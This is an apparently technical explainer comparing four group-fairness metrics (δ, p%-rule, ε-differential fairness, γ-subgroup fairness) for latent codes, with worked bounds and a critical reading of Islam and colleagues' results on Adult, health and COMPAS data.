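This inequality comes from privacy research, where Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) proved it for differential privacy in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*. Their version bounds the total variation distance, so it also holds for any combination of classes. Ghazi and Issa (2023) use the same bound in *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy*. Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues (2026) write it as tanh(ε/2) in *Picture the Epsilon*. This is never more than ε/2 and is very close to it when ε is small, so halving ε is a quick way to estimate the largest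 possible gap.

The limit on gaps also limits γ. If γ covers groups defined by the same attributes as ε, then the rate for any of these groups and the rate for everyone outside it are both averages of intersectional rates. The gap between these two averages can't exceed the largest gap between intersectional groups, and γ is at most a quarter of that largest gap.

| If ε is | every p%-rule value is at least | every gap is at most | γ is at most |
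|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 90 | 0.053 | 0.013 |
| 0.223 | 80 | 0.111 | 0.028 |
| 0.693 | 50 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 2.303 | 10 | 0.818 | 0.205 |

Actual values can be well inside these limits. For one of the hospital codes that Islam and colleagues trained, ε is 0.275, which guarantees p%-rule values of at least 76, gaps of at most 0.137 and a γ of at most 0.034. The lowest p%-rule value they report for this code is 84, the largest δ is 0.078, and γ is 0.021.

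### Training against ε or γ

An experiment by Foulds and colleagues shows how one-sided the relation between ε and γ can be. They trained neural networks to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data, adding a penalty for either ε or γ. These are the results when they counted each defendant's predicted class:

| Penalty during training | ε | γ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.897 | 0.062 |
| On γ | 0.825 | 0.017 |
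| On ε | 0.207 | 0.015 |

Penalising γ cut γ by almost three quarters but hardly changed ε. Penalising ε reduced both. The two penalised models have nearly the same γ, but the largest ratio between groups is about 2.3 with the γ penalty and 1.2 with the ε penalty.

The results on Adult are less clear-cut. Penalising ε again gave the lower γ (0.003, compared with 0.017), but ε only fell from 2.12 to 1.60. At an ε of 1.60, the inequality allows a γ of up to 0.17, so it did not guarantee a γ as low as 0.003.

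Foulds and colleagues also trained a model with the 80% level, ε = 0.223, as its target. They didn't train a matching model for γ because there is no straightforward way to enforce the 80% rule with it. As the table of limits shows, a code at the 80% level must have a γ of at most 0.028, but a code with a much lower γ can still be far below 80%.

### Equal gaps, different ratios

Rare classes are one reason why a small δ or γ doesn't guarantee a small ε. Here are three invented two-class codes for two groups of equal size, with the rates for the first class:

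| Code | Group 1 | Group 2 | δ | γ | p%-rule value | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 90 | 0.105 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 50 | 0.693 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.00225 | 10 | 2.303 |

Codes A and B are equally fair by δ and γ, and C is fairer than both. By the p%-rule and ε, A is the fairest and C the least fair. The two pairs of metrics therefore rank A and C in opposite orders, even though all the calculations are correct.

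To bound the p%-rule value from below using δ, we also need m, the lowest rate that any group has in any class. The value is at least 100 × m/(m + δ). If δ is 0.05 and m is at least 0.20, the value is at least 80. In code C, m is 0.001 and the formula gives 10, which is the actual value.

Such disagreements also occur in real systems. Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, showed photographs of faces to eight AI models and asked them questions about hiring, policing and health. They counted adverse answers, such as judging from a photograph that someone is sick. These are answers rather than latent codes, but the arithmetic is the same:

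| Model and topic | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Gap (percentage points) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, health | 0.1% (Asian) | 0.9% (Black) | 0.8 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, hiring | 0.8% (women) | 3.5% (men) | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.2, health | 46.2% (women) | 58.0% (men) | 11.8 | 1.3 |

The model with the largest gap has the smallest ratio, so Khazaie and colleagues report both. But the ninefold ratio deserves some caution. The test used 171 photographs of Asian people and six health questions with an adverse answer, which gives 1,026 answers. If the 0.1% rate pools all of them, it represents a single adverse answer, and a second would have halved the ratio.

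*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey, cites Žliobaitė, who advises against ratios because they are harder to interpret. The InternVL3 result somewhat supports that advice, but a gap of 0.8 points is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) treats a difference below 0.1 as broadly acceptable, but calls this a research convention, not a legal standard. With worst-class reporting, the p%-rule's 80% threshold is almost always stricter than this limit. Any code with a p%-rule value of at least 80 has a δ of at most 0.111, so it can exceed the 0.1 limit only slightly. Code C easily meets the 0.1 limit but has a p%-rule value of only 10.

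For two groups and two classes, you can calculate the rates from δ and the p%-rule value. In the rarer class, the higher rate is δ/(1 − p/100), and subtracting δ gives the lower one. For gender, Islam and colleagues report a δ of 0.100 and a p%-rule value of 63.1 for one of their "hard-working" codes. The rates in the rarer class are therefore about 27% and 17%, though you can't tell from these two numbers which rate is the women's.

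### Three choices that separate the metrics

| Metric | Difference or ratio | Groups | Weighted by group size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (δ-DP) | Difference | Single-attribute | No |
| p%-rule | Ratio | Single-attribute | No |
| Differential fairness (ε-DF) | Ratio | Intersectional | No |
| Subgroup fairness (γ-SF) | Difference from the population | Single-attribute and intersectional | Yes |

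These choices are independent, so other combinations are possible. For example, Shkabrii and colleagues measure unweighted differences between the four gender-and-age groups in COMPAS. This combination would detect the disparity in the police raid example.

Each of the four metrics can reveal something that the others don't show on their own.

γ is the only one that depends on how many people belong to the affected group. It can also cover groups defined by numeric attributes, such as everyone over a certain age.

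δ shows how large a disparity is in percentage points, whatever the size of the group. Suppose a class contains 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority, while in another code the rates are 8% and 1%. The p%-rule value is 12.5 and ε is 2.08 for both codes. If the minority is 1% of the population, γ is below 0.01 for both. But δ is 0.70 for the first code and 0.07 for the second.

The p%-rule can identify an attribute with a large relative disparity even if the class is rare and the group is small. In that case, δ and γ can both be tiny, and ε for intersections doesn't show whether a single attribute is enough to produce the disparity. Computing ε for each attribute separately would give the same information as the p%-rule.

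ε can detect a relative disparity that exists only between small intersectional groups. Suppose white women and white men each make up 49% of a population, and non-white women and non-white men 1% each. A class contains 10% of both white groups, 16% of non-white women and 4% of non-white men. The rate is then 10% for white and for non-white people, and it differs by only 0.24 percentage points between women and men. The p%-rule value is 100 for race and 98 for gender, and γ is 0.0006. ε is ln 4, or 1.39, because non-white women are four times as likely as non-white men to be in the class.

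## What happened when all four were computed on the same codes?

Islam and colleagues computed all four metrics on codes from three datasets, and the metrics often disagreed about which model was fairest. Each of the four models they compared on the Adult data came first on at least one metric. Some of the disagreements follow from the metrics' definitions, and others probably come from how Islam and colleagues built and chose the models.

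### Training with a penalty on ε

Without a fairness penalty, the models learn by maximising a quantity called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). For one person, it is

E_q[ln p(x | z) + ln p(z)] − E_q[ln q(z | x)]

Here x is the person's recorded data, z is a code class, and q(z | x) is the probability that the encoder gives that class. E_q means an average over the classes, weighted by these probabilities. The first term is high when the encoder gives high probability to classes that make the person's data probable, and the second depends on how common each class is under the model. The last term favours spreading the probabilities across classes when the data don't clearly indicate one. The ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data), so a high ELBO guarantees a good fit. The full objective also includes the priors that tie a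 class to a meaning such as "hard-working".

Training adjusts the encoder in many small steps, and each step depends on how a slight change would affect the objective. Drawing a class at random gets in the way, because a slight change in the probabilities usually leaves the drawn class the same. The Gumbel-Softmax trick replaces the draw with a smooth approximation. If π_k is the encoder's probability for class k, the trick draws a random number g_k for each class, from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, and computes

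z_k = exp((g_k + ln π_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp((g_j + ln π_j)/τ)

Picking the class with the largest g_k + ln π_k would select class k with probability π_k, like an ordinary random draw. The formula approaches that choice as the temperature τ falls towards 0. For example, if the encoder's probabilities are 86% and 14% and the random numbers g_k are 0.2 and 1.1, the result is 0.71 for the first class and 0.29 for the second at a temperature of 1, and 0.9999 and 0.0001 at a temperature of 0.1. Islam and colleagues lower the temperature during training.

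To make the code fairer, they minimise

−ELBO + λ × max(0, ε − ε₀)

with the ELBO added up over people. The second part is a hinge penalty, which is zero until ε exceeds the target ε₀ and then grows in proportion. Islam and colleagues usually set the target to 0, so any disparity between intersectional groups incurs a penalty. The weight λ sets how much fit the model gives up for a lower ε.

Computing ε during training is difficult because each step uses only a small batch of 128 or 256 people. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a batch of 128 contains 1.3 of its members on average, and about 28% of batches contain none. Islam and colleagues therefore keep running counts of how many people each group has and how many of them are in each class. After each batch, they update every count N:

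N ← (1 − ρ) × N + ρ × (n/m) × (count in the batch)

where n is the size of the training set, m is the size of the batch and ρ is a fixed step size. For example, let n be 12,800, m be 128 and ρ be 0.1, and suppose the running count for a group is 128. A batch with three members suggests a total of 300, which raises the count to about 145. A batch with none lowers it to about 115. They then compute ε from the running counts, adding a small constant to each to keep ε finite.

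Models of this kind are prone to posterior collapse, in which the encoder ignores the data and, for example, puts everyone in the same class. A collapsed code would get perfect values on all four metrics, so the metrics only make sense alongside a measure of how informative the code is. Islam and colleagues reduced the risk of collapse by restarting training from different random settings and normalising the encoder's outputs within each batch. Their model of criminal justice still collapsed, so they trained part of it to predict jail time before training the whole model.

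### Which models they compared

On two of the datasets, Islam and colleagues compared four models:

- GS-VAE is a standard variational autoencoder with a discrete code. It uses neural networks both to produce the code and to reconstruct the data from it, and has no fairness penalty.
- GS-VFAE adapts the variational fair autoencoder, a model for continuous codes. It receives the protected attributes separately when it reconstructs the data, so the code has less reason to contain them.
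- The "Vanilla" model replaces the reconstruction network with an explicit statistical model and has no fairness penalty.
- The "DF" model is the Vanilla model with the penalty on ε.

Each fair model had an advantage on one metric, because Islam and colleagues used that metric to choose its final version. They first chose the Vanilla model with the highest log-likelihood on held-out development data. They gave the DF model the same settings, including the random seed, and tried 30 values of λ between 0.1 and 100. Among the versions whose log-likelihood was at most about 2% worse than the Vanilla model's, they took the one with the lowest ε. GS-VFAE has no λ, so they searched over all its settings. They applied a similar allowance relative to GS-VAE, but chose the version with the lowest demographic parity gap, averaged over the protected attributes.

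They then computed the metrics on test data that they had not used for training or selection, reporting the worst class for each.

### The "hard-working" code

For Adult, the statistical model is naïve Bayes (NB). These are the results for about 16,280 people in the test data:

| Metric | GS-VAE | GS-VFAE | Vanilla-NB | DF-NB | Fairest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.372 | 0.329 | 0.739 | 0.221 | DF-NB |
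| γ | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.024 | 0.005 | GS-VFAE |
| δ, race | 0.041 | 0.021 | 0.059 | 0.011 | DF-NB |
| δ, gender | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.100 | 0.020 | GS-VAE |
| δ, nationality | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.008 | Vanilla-NB |
| p%-rule, race | 91.5 | 95.1 | 76.1 | 96.5 | DF-NB |
| p%-rule, gender | 98.9 | 98.4 | 63.1 | 93.6 | GS-VAE |
| p%-rule, nationality | 97.7 | 97.3 | 98.3 | 97.4 | Vanilla-NB |

Islam and colleagues accurately call DF-NB the fairest model by ε and several other metrics, but it comes first in only three of the eight rows. Someone who cared only about gender would choose GS-VAE, which has no fairness penalty.

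GS-VAE's codes also look fair on each attribute separately but unfair for combinations of attributes. The p%-rule values are all above 90%, well above the 80% threshold. But an ε of 0.372 means that in some class, one intersectional group's rate is only 69% of another's. If the disparities for race, gender and nationality simply compounded, the ratio would be about 0.915 × 0.989 × 0.977, or 88%. So most of the disparity seems specific to particular combinations of attributes, although chance variation in small groups could also produce it.

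For Vanilla-NB, by contrast, multiplying the three p%-rule values gives 47%, and its ε corresponds to 48%, so ε adds little to the single-attribute ratios. The multiplication is only a rough guide because attributes such as race and nationality are correlated. DF-NB is the only one of the four that meets the 80% level for intersectional groups, with an ε corresponding to just over 80%.

γ prefers GS-VFAE to DF-NB because it gives more weight to large groups. Women and men are both large groups, and a gap between them can contribute up to a quarter of its size to γ. DF-NB's gender gap of 0.020 could therefore account for its entire γ of 0.005, whereas GS-VFAE's gap of 0.007 contributes less than 0.002. ε depends only on the most extreme pair of groups, whose ratio is 72% under GS-VFAE and 80% under DF-NB.

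The fairest model for each attribute is the same by gap and by ratio, but the order of the others sometimes differs. For nationality, DF-NB has a smaller gap than GS-VAE (0.008 against 0.011) but a slightly worse ratio (97.4 against 97.7) because of the size of the classes. Together, the gap and the ratio imply that the higher rate in the rarer class is about 30% for DF-NB and 47% for GS-VAE, so a gap of the same size lowers DF-NB's ratio more.

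Islam and colleagues chose GS-VFAE for its average gap across the three attributes, but GS-VFAE and DF-NB have the same average gap on the test data, 0.013, so the selection procedure explains less than one might expect. DF-NB has a smaller gap for race than for gender, and GS-VFAE has the reverse.

The autoencoders are harder to compare with the naïve Bayes models because their classes may not mean the same thing. GS-VAE's ε is half that of Vanilla-NB, though neither has a fairness penalty, possibly because the priors in Vanilla-NB tie a class to high income, which is more common among men in these data. GS-VAE has no such priors, so its code may have a low gender gap without representing hard work at all.

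Comparing Vanilla-NB with DF-NB avoids this problem, since they have the same structure and settings apart from the penalty. Six of the eight values improve, most of them by a lot, while both values for nationality get slightly worse. The penalty depends only on the most extreme pair of intersectional groups, so a disparity that doesn't affect that pair can grow without increasing the penalty.

Islam and colleagues measured cluster quality in three ways. Mutual information measures how much, on average, a person's class reveals about the recorded facts. The Calinski-Harabasz score is higher when clusters are compact and far apart, and the Davies-Bouldin score is lower when they are well separated.

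| Measure | GS-VAE | GS-VFAE | Vanilla-NB | DF-NB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.132 | 0.087 | 0.137 | 0.097 |
| Calinski-Harabasz | 1,392 | 850 | 1,510 | 949 |
| Davies-Bouldin | 3.35 | 4.29 | 2.78 | 3.83 |

DF-NB's mutual information is 29% lower than Vanilla-NB's and its Calinski-Harabasz score is 37% lower, though Islam and colleagues describe the loss in performance from adding fairness as small. DF-NB does better on all three measures than GS-VFAE, the other model designed for fairness. GS-VAE keeps nearly all of Vanilla-NB's mutual information with much lower disparities, which makes it a strong competitor unless the user needs a class that represents "hard-working" or cares mainly about intersectional groups.

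### The length-of-stay code

Islam and colleagues clustered the Heritage Health Prize data with a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), which treats each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud of points. The inputs were numbers such as a patient's estimated mortality and counts of drugs and laboratory tests. The three clusters may represent short, medium and long hospital stays.

| Metric | GS-VAE | GS-VFAE | Vanilla-GMM | DF-GMM | Fairest |
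|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1.385 | 1.123 | 2.269 | 0.275 | DF-GMM |
| γ | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.064 | 0.021 | DF-GMM |
| δ, age | 0.335 | 0.320 | 0.416 | 0.078 | DF-GMM |
| δ, gender | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.104 | 0.049 | GS-VFAE |
| p%-rule, age | 32.3 | 39.1 | 16.1 | 84.3 | DF-GMM |
| p%-rule, gender | 83.5 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 90.0 | DF-GMM |

The metrics agree much more here. The disparity between age groups is so large in the first three models that DF-GMM ranks first on every metric sensitive to age. The penalty reduces ε from 2.269 to 0.275, so the largest ratio between two intersectional groups falls from 9.7 to 1.3. DF-GMM's worst intersectional ratio is still 76%, below the 80% level, although both of its p%-rule values are above 80%.

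Gender is the exception. DF-GMM has a larger gender gap than GS-VFAE (0.049 against 0.040) but a better gender ratio (90 against 84). This can happen because the largest gap and the lowest ratio may come from different classes, and the size of a class affects them differently. In any class, the gap equals the higher rate multiplied by one minus the ratio:

- Under DF-GMM, no gender ratio is below 90%. A gap of 0.049 therefore requires a higher rate of at least 0.049/0.10, or about 49%. The largest gap must be in a class that contains about half of one gender or more.
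- Under GS-VFAE, the lowest ratio is 84% and no gap exceeds 0.040. The higher rate in the class with the lowest ratio is therefore at most 0.040/0.157, or about 26%.

DF-GMM thus has a slightly larger difference in a common class, and GS-VFAE has a larger relative difference in a less common one. If the hospital allocates beds by class, the gap better shows how many patients the difference affects. If the less common class is for long stays, the ratio may matter more to the patients who need them.

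DF-GMM's γ also reflects a disparity that the single-attribute metrics don't measure. A group defined by one attribute can contribute at most a quarter of that attribute's gap to γ. For age, that maximum is 0.0195. The reported γ is 0.021, so it must come from an intersectional group, such as older women.

The fairer code is much less informative. Mutual information falls from 0.106 for Vanilla-GMM to 0.044 for DF-GMM, and the Calinski-Harabasz score falls from 1,445 to 597. Both DF-GMM scores are also lower than those for GS-VAE and GS-VFAE. A rule that limits the loss in log-likelihood to about 2% evidently doesn't prevent a loss of more than half on other measures, so anyone who uses such a rule should also check how informative the classes still are.

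### The risk-of-crime code

For COMPAS, Islam and colleagues built a "special purpose" (SP) model with two latent variables. The first represents a defendant's risk of crime as low, medium or high, and is inferred from juvenile misdemeanours, juvenile felonies, previous crimes, the COMPAS score and jail time. The second has two classes and is meant to represent "systems of oppression", such as racism and poverty passed down through generations. The model links this variable to the defendant's age, the degree of the charge and jail time. It predicts jail time as a weighted sum of the two latent variables and the degree of the charge.

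Islam and colleagues propose showing the fairer risk score beside the original to judges who already use COMPAS, which might encourage the judges to think critically about COMPAS and its limitations. The researchers present the model as an illustration and say that experts in criminal justice, law and social science would have to examine it before any real use.

They penalised ε only for the risk-of-crime variable. Their reasoning is that demographic groups are not inherently more or less prone to crime, so observed differences mainly reflect unfair social conditions. There was no straightforward way to extend the autoencoders to this model, which leaves two versions to compare:

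| Measure | Vanilla-SP | DF-SP |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 1.744 | 1.304 |
| γ | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| δ, race | 0.143 | 0.074 |
| δ, gender | 0.093 | 0.048 |
| p%-rule, race | 40.8 | 41.1 |
| p%-rule, gender | 43.9 | 51.6 |
| R² for jail time | 0.274 | 0.112 |

Every fairness metric improves, but by very different amounts. The race gap falls by almost half, while the p%-rule value for race hardly changes. The penalty therefore appears to remove much of the racial disparity or almost none of it, depending on which of the two metrics is reported.

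The gap can shrink without the ratio improving if a class becomes rarer for both groups. If the largest gap and the lowest ratio come from the same class, the published values imply rates of about 24% and 10% for the two racial groups under Vanilla-SP, and about 13% and 5% under DF-SP. Both rates fall by nearly half, so the gap does too, but one group remains about 2.4 times as likely as the other to be in the class. Islam and colleagues don't publish the rates, so this is only the simplest explanation. If the gap and the ratio come from different classes, the rates in the class with the lowest ratio would be even lower.

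Which metric is more relevant depends on how a court would use the class. If judges detained everyone in it, the change would roughly halve the number of extra people detained per hundred in the worse-off group, a benefit the ratio doesn't reflect. But someone in that group would still be 2.4 times as likely to be detained as someone in the other group, which the smaller gap doesn't show. DF-SP also remains far from parity for intersectional groups, since an ε of 1.304 means that one group's rate is 3.7 times another's in at least one class.

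The penalty made the model much worse at predicting jail time. R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model explains, fell from 27% to 11%. The log-likelihood of jail time fell by about 4%, from −1.301 to −1.358. Islam and colleagues call this "a little sacrifice", which seems to understate the loss, since R² fell by more than half.

They also measured how much the risk variable reveals about whether defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years. The mutual information was 0.079 for the original COMPAS score, 0.072 for Vanilla-SP and 0.048 for DF-SP. Vanilla-SP comes close to COMPAS, as one might expect of a model that uses the COMPAS score as an input, but DF-SP's mutual information is a third lower than Vanilla-SP's.

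### The second latent variable

Islam and colleagues also computed the four metrics for "systems of oppression", which they did not penalise:

| Metric | Vanilla-SP | DF-SP |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| γ | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| δ, race | 0.027 | 0.015 |
| δ, gender | 0.003 | 0.019 |
| p%-rule, race | 94.3 | 96.9 |
| p%-rule, gender | 99.4 | 96.1 |

They write that Vanilla-SP does better here, and suggest that reducing a disparity in one variable can increase it in the other because both affect jail time. The results support this explanation for gender but not for race, where both metrics improve. The changes in ε and γ are also very small.

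A more basic problem is that parity may be the wrong aim for this variable. If it measured the effects of racism and sexism, its values should differ between the groups that suffer from them and the groups that don't. But under Vanilla-SP, no group's rate is more than 9% higher than another's. Either these defendants experience oppression almost equally, which contradicts the theory behind the model, or the variable measures something else. The second explanation seems more likely, and it illustrates Jacobs and Wallach's warning about inferring things that nobody can observe. None of the four metrics can be used to check whether a class is named correctly.

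### Jail times

Finally, Islam and colleagues used both versions of the model to generate average jail times, in days, for the four intersectional groups:

| Group | Vanilla-SP | DF-SP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white men | 17.68 | 17.87 | +1% |
| White men | 8.38 | 12.60 | +50% |
| Non-white women | 7.45 | 13.08 | +76% |
| White women | 7.19 | 15.84 | +120% |

Under DF-SP, the ratio of the longest average jail time to the shortest fell from 2.5 to 1.4. This happened because times rose for every other group, while non-white men, who already had the longest times, did not get shorter ones. This is levelling down, the objection that Maheshwari and colleagues raise against ε. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that reaching parity this way may conflict with the aims of criminal justice reformers.

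These averages are model predictions, not sentences anyone served. Both models describe the same actual jail times, so their averages can't both be accurate. DF-SP is more likely to be wrong because it fits jail time less well. The result still shows what could happen if a court relied on such a model. The metrics on the risk-of-crime code would not reveal the problem, because they all improved while predicted jail times for white women more than doubled.

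### How much the rankings can support

All of these results come from one team, whose three members also helped to devise differential fairness. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the tables include the rows in which the team's own models lose. But the team penalised ε and also used it to select the DF models, and nobody has published a matching set of models trained on γ, the gap or the ratio. So it is unclear how much of DF-NB's and DF-GMM's success is due to penalising ε in particular, and how much any fairness penalty would have achieved.

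Islam and colleagues report a single value per metric for each selected model, without error bars. The missing error bars matter little for a change in ε from 2.269 to 0.275, but much more for the nationality row on Adult, where the gaps range from 0.004 to 0.011, and for γ, where a model with 0.003 ranks ahead of one with 0.005. In these two cases, a different random seed might change which model ranks first.

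The data are also old. Adult dates from 1994, and the COMPAS records and the health competition date from the early 2010s. Islam and colleagues warn against reading too much into the COMPAS results because of that dataset's known flaws. The particular rankings might not hold with newer data, but the disagreements that follow from the metrics' definitions, such as those caused by rare classes and small groups, would still arise.

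### Later studies

No other study appears to report all four metrics on the same codes. Fair clustering papers usually report some version of balance, which depends on the mix of groups inside each cluster. For example, *Interpretable Fair Clustering* (2025) reports the lowest share any group has in any cluster and a measure of how mixed the clusters are.

*Fair Model-Based Clustering* by Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) is the closest in design. They also train a mixture model to maximise likelihood with a fairness penalty, but they penalise the worst-class gap between two groups instead of ε. They chose a difference over a ratio because it makes training more numerically stable. In their experiments, codes with a smaller gap also had better balance.

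This agreement has limits. With only two groups, there are no intersections where the metrics could differ, and in rare clusters the gap between groups can still be small when their ratio is far from 1. Park and colleagues cite a theorem that balance differs from its ideal value by at most the sum of the gaps over all clusters. As stated, this can't be true in general. Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, and one cluster contains ten people from one group and one from the other, with everyone else in a second cluster. The gaps add up to 0.018, but balance is 0.1 instead of the ideal 1.

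Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering*, come nearest to repeating the comparison. They sort people into ten clusters and report four measures that resemble the four metrics:

- The subgroup gap resembles γ, but covers only the groups defined by all the attributes together and adds up the differences over all clusters.
- The marginal gap does the same for groups defined by one attribute. It plays the role of δ, although it still weights groups by size.
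- Subgroup balance is the lowest ratio of cluster rates between any two intersectional groups. It equals e^(−ε).
- Marginal balance is the lowest such ratio for a single attribute, which is the p%-rule value divided by 100.

COVA-FC, the paper's own method, usually had smaller gaps and better ratios than earlier methods at a similar clustering cost, so the choice of metric mostly didn't change which method looked best. On Adult, divided into 16 groups by gender, race, age and marital status, COVA-FC reached a subgroup balance above 0. Two earlier methods, VFC and FairKM, stayed at 0 because at least one group had no members in some cluster, which corresponds to an infinite ε. A balance of 0 can't show whether one of these two methods is better than the other, or whether either has improved.

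Lee and colleagues therefore use the gaps as their main measures. They note that a ratio of 0 is unavoidable when a group has fewer members than there are clusters, since six people can't occupy all ten clusters. Islam and colleagues had at most three classes and added a constant to their counts, so they didn't face this problem in the same form.

But size-weighted gaps can fail just as badly in the opposite direction. In an example from Lee and colleagues, each of 256 people has a different combination of eight two-valued attributes. An encoder puts everyone with one value of the first attribute in cluster 1 and everyone else in cluster 2, so the first attribute alone determines the code. Each combination defines a group of one person, so γ for these 256 groups alone is only 0.002. If γ also covers single-attribute groups, it is 0.25, the highest value possible. For the first attribute,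 δ is 1, the p%-rule value is 0, and ε is infinite.

A milder version occurs in real data. Lee and colleagues clustered 1,994 US communities with 18 attributes. These attributes divide the communities into 1,180 groups, which average fewer than two members each. When they trained the code to equalise only these tiny groups, larger disparities remained for single attributes and pairs of attributes. Adding those broader groups to the training objective reduced the disparities substantially and widened the subgroup gap only slightly.

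## What does a fair code guarantee about later decisions?

The owner of a latent code often can't inspect the decisions that other people base on it. The metrics can still limit how unequal those decisions are, as long as the downstream classifier (the model or rule that makes them) receives only each person's code class. If the encoder is random, the classifier must receive a single class for each person, drawn once according to the encoder's probabilities.

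Let a_k be the probability that the classifier accepts someone in class k. A deterministic rule sets each a_k to 0 or 1, while a randomized rule can also use values in between. The classifier receives only a person's class, so a_k is the same for every group, and the acceptance rate of group s is Σ_k q_k(s) a_k.

### A limit on the gap

The gap in acceptance rates between two groups is at most the total variation distance between their codes. Let s be the group with the higher acceptance rate.

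1. The gap is Σ_k [q_k(s) − q_k(s′)] × a_k.
2. Some of the differences in brackets are positive and some are negative. Let T be the total of the positive ones. Each group's code rates add up to 1, so the negative ones add up to −T.
3. The absolute differences therefore add up to 2T. Total variation distance is half of that sum, so it equals T.
4. Since a_k lies between 0 and 1, the sum in step 1 is largest when a_k is 1 in every class with a positive difference and 0 in the others. The gap is then T.

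A classifier that accepts exactly the classes in which s is more common reaches the limit, so no lower limit holds for all classifiers.

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) states the same limit in terms of guessing people's groups from their codes. The best strategy is to guess, for each code, the group in which that code is more common. The average of this strategy's accuracy in the two groups is ½ + T/2. If no strategy can do better than a coin toss, then T is 0 and later decisions can't produce a gap between the groups.

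### A limit on the ratio

Differential fairness limits each group's acceptance rate to at most e^ε times any other group's. The proof is the one Foulds and colleagues use for average benefits, with the benefit of being in class k set to a_k, the chance of acceptance for that class. Replacing a_k with 1 − a_k proves the same limit for rejection rates.

The decision is therefore also differentially fair, with an ε no higher than the code's. Its p%-rule value can't be lower than the code's either. If the ratio between the rates at which women and men are assigned to a class is at least 80% for every class, any decision based on the class also has a ratio of at least 80% for both acceptances and rejections.

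The "hard-working" code that Islam and colleagues trained with a fairness penalty had an ε of 0.221 on the test data. If the class rates in the test data hold for the people the code is used on, then for any decision based on a sampled class, the decision rates of any two intersectional groups have a ratio of at least 80%. These rates differ by at most 0.11, by the earlier limit on gaps.

### Four classes with a gap of 0.20

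The worst-class δ and γ don't carry over like this. Here is an invented code for two groups of equal size:

| Code class | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap | Lower ÷ higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 43% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 43% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 43% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 43% |

A lender that accepts classes 1 and 2 accepts 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 2, a gap of 0.40, which is twice the code's δ of 0.20. γ also doubles, from 0.05 for the code to 0.10 for the decision. The ratio between the groups' rates stays at 43%, because 0.30/0.70 equals 0.15/0.35.

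With two or three classes this can't happen. The differences add up to zero, so with three classes one of them must balance the other two, which makes it equal to the total variation distance. All the codes that Islam and colleagues tested have two or three classes, so δ is a real limit for them. For example, their fairer length-of-stay code has a δ of 0.078 for age, so no decision based on a sampled class could have a larger age gap in the same data. With four or more classes, the gap can reach the Kδ/2 given earlier, with K/2 rounded down, and γ can grow by the same factor.

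A classifier can also accept two groups at equal rates when the code's distribution differs between them. If the lender accepts classes 1 and 3 instead, it accepts half of each group, although anyone could guess a person's group from this code with 70% accuracy. A high total variation distance means that a classifier could accept the groups at very different rates, but checking whether a particular classifier does so requires looking at its decisions.

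### When the classifier sees more than a class

The proofs fail if the classifier uses the encoder's probabilities instead of a sampled class. Suppose an encoder gives every woman a 60% chance of class 1, while it gives 60% of men a 100% chance and the other men no chance. The average is 60% for both groups, so all four metrics show exact parity when computed from soft counts, which add up class probabilities. But a classifier that uses the probabilities can accept everyone whose chance of class 1 is either 100% or 0%, and so accept every man and no woman. A classifier that uses only each person's most likely class also gets unequal inputs, because that class is 1 for all the women but only 60% of the men.

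Islam and colleagues estimate ε from soft counts, so their values describe a class sampled from each person's class probabilities. Drawing a class repeatedly for the same person would also weaken the guarantee, because the draws gradually reveal those probabilities. It is safest to compute the metrics on exactly what the later model will receive.

Other data about the same people can undo the guarantee completely. The simplest case is a classifier that also receives the protected attribute. If class 1 contains half of all women and half of all men, a lender can accept only the men in it, which produces a gap of 0.50 between the acceptance rates of men and women.

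Data that look harmless can have the same effect. Suppose a lender knows each person's code class and whether they live in the north or south of a city:

| | Class 1, north | Class 1, south | Class 2, north | Class 2, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Half of each gender is in class 1 and half of each lives in the north, so neither fact alone helps predict gender. Together they reveal it, so the lender can accept every woman and no man. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that two sets of features can each be perfectly fair but as unfair as possible when combined. Their proof is for equalized odds, and they note that analogous results hold for demographic parity.

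The table shows an extreme case. If the code and the other data are independent within every group, their ratios at most multiply, so the combined ε is at most the sum of the two separate values. The owner of a code will rarely know whether this independence holds for someone else's data.

### When the population changes

Code rates describe a particular population. Lechner and colleagues prove that no useful code can guarantee parity for every population. For any classifier that accepts some people and rejects others, one can imagine a population in which it accepts everyone in one group and rejects everyone in the other. They conclude that the search for codes that guarantee fairness across tasks is "basically a futile effort".

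That conclusion is too strong for most practical purposes, since the proof allows any population and doesn't show how much harm an ordinary change would do. One of the paper's examples is also weaker than it looks. In it, a bank branch takes a code designed on 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another, and uses it for 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. Parity compares rates within groups, so a change in the groups' sizes doesn't affect it. It depends on whether the 80 applicants resemble the 10,000.

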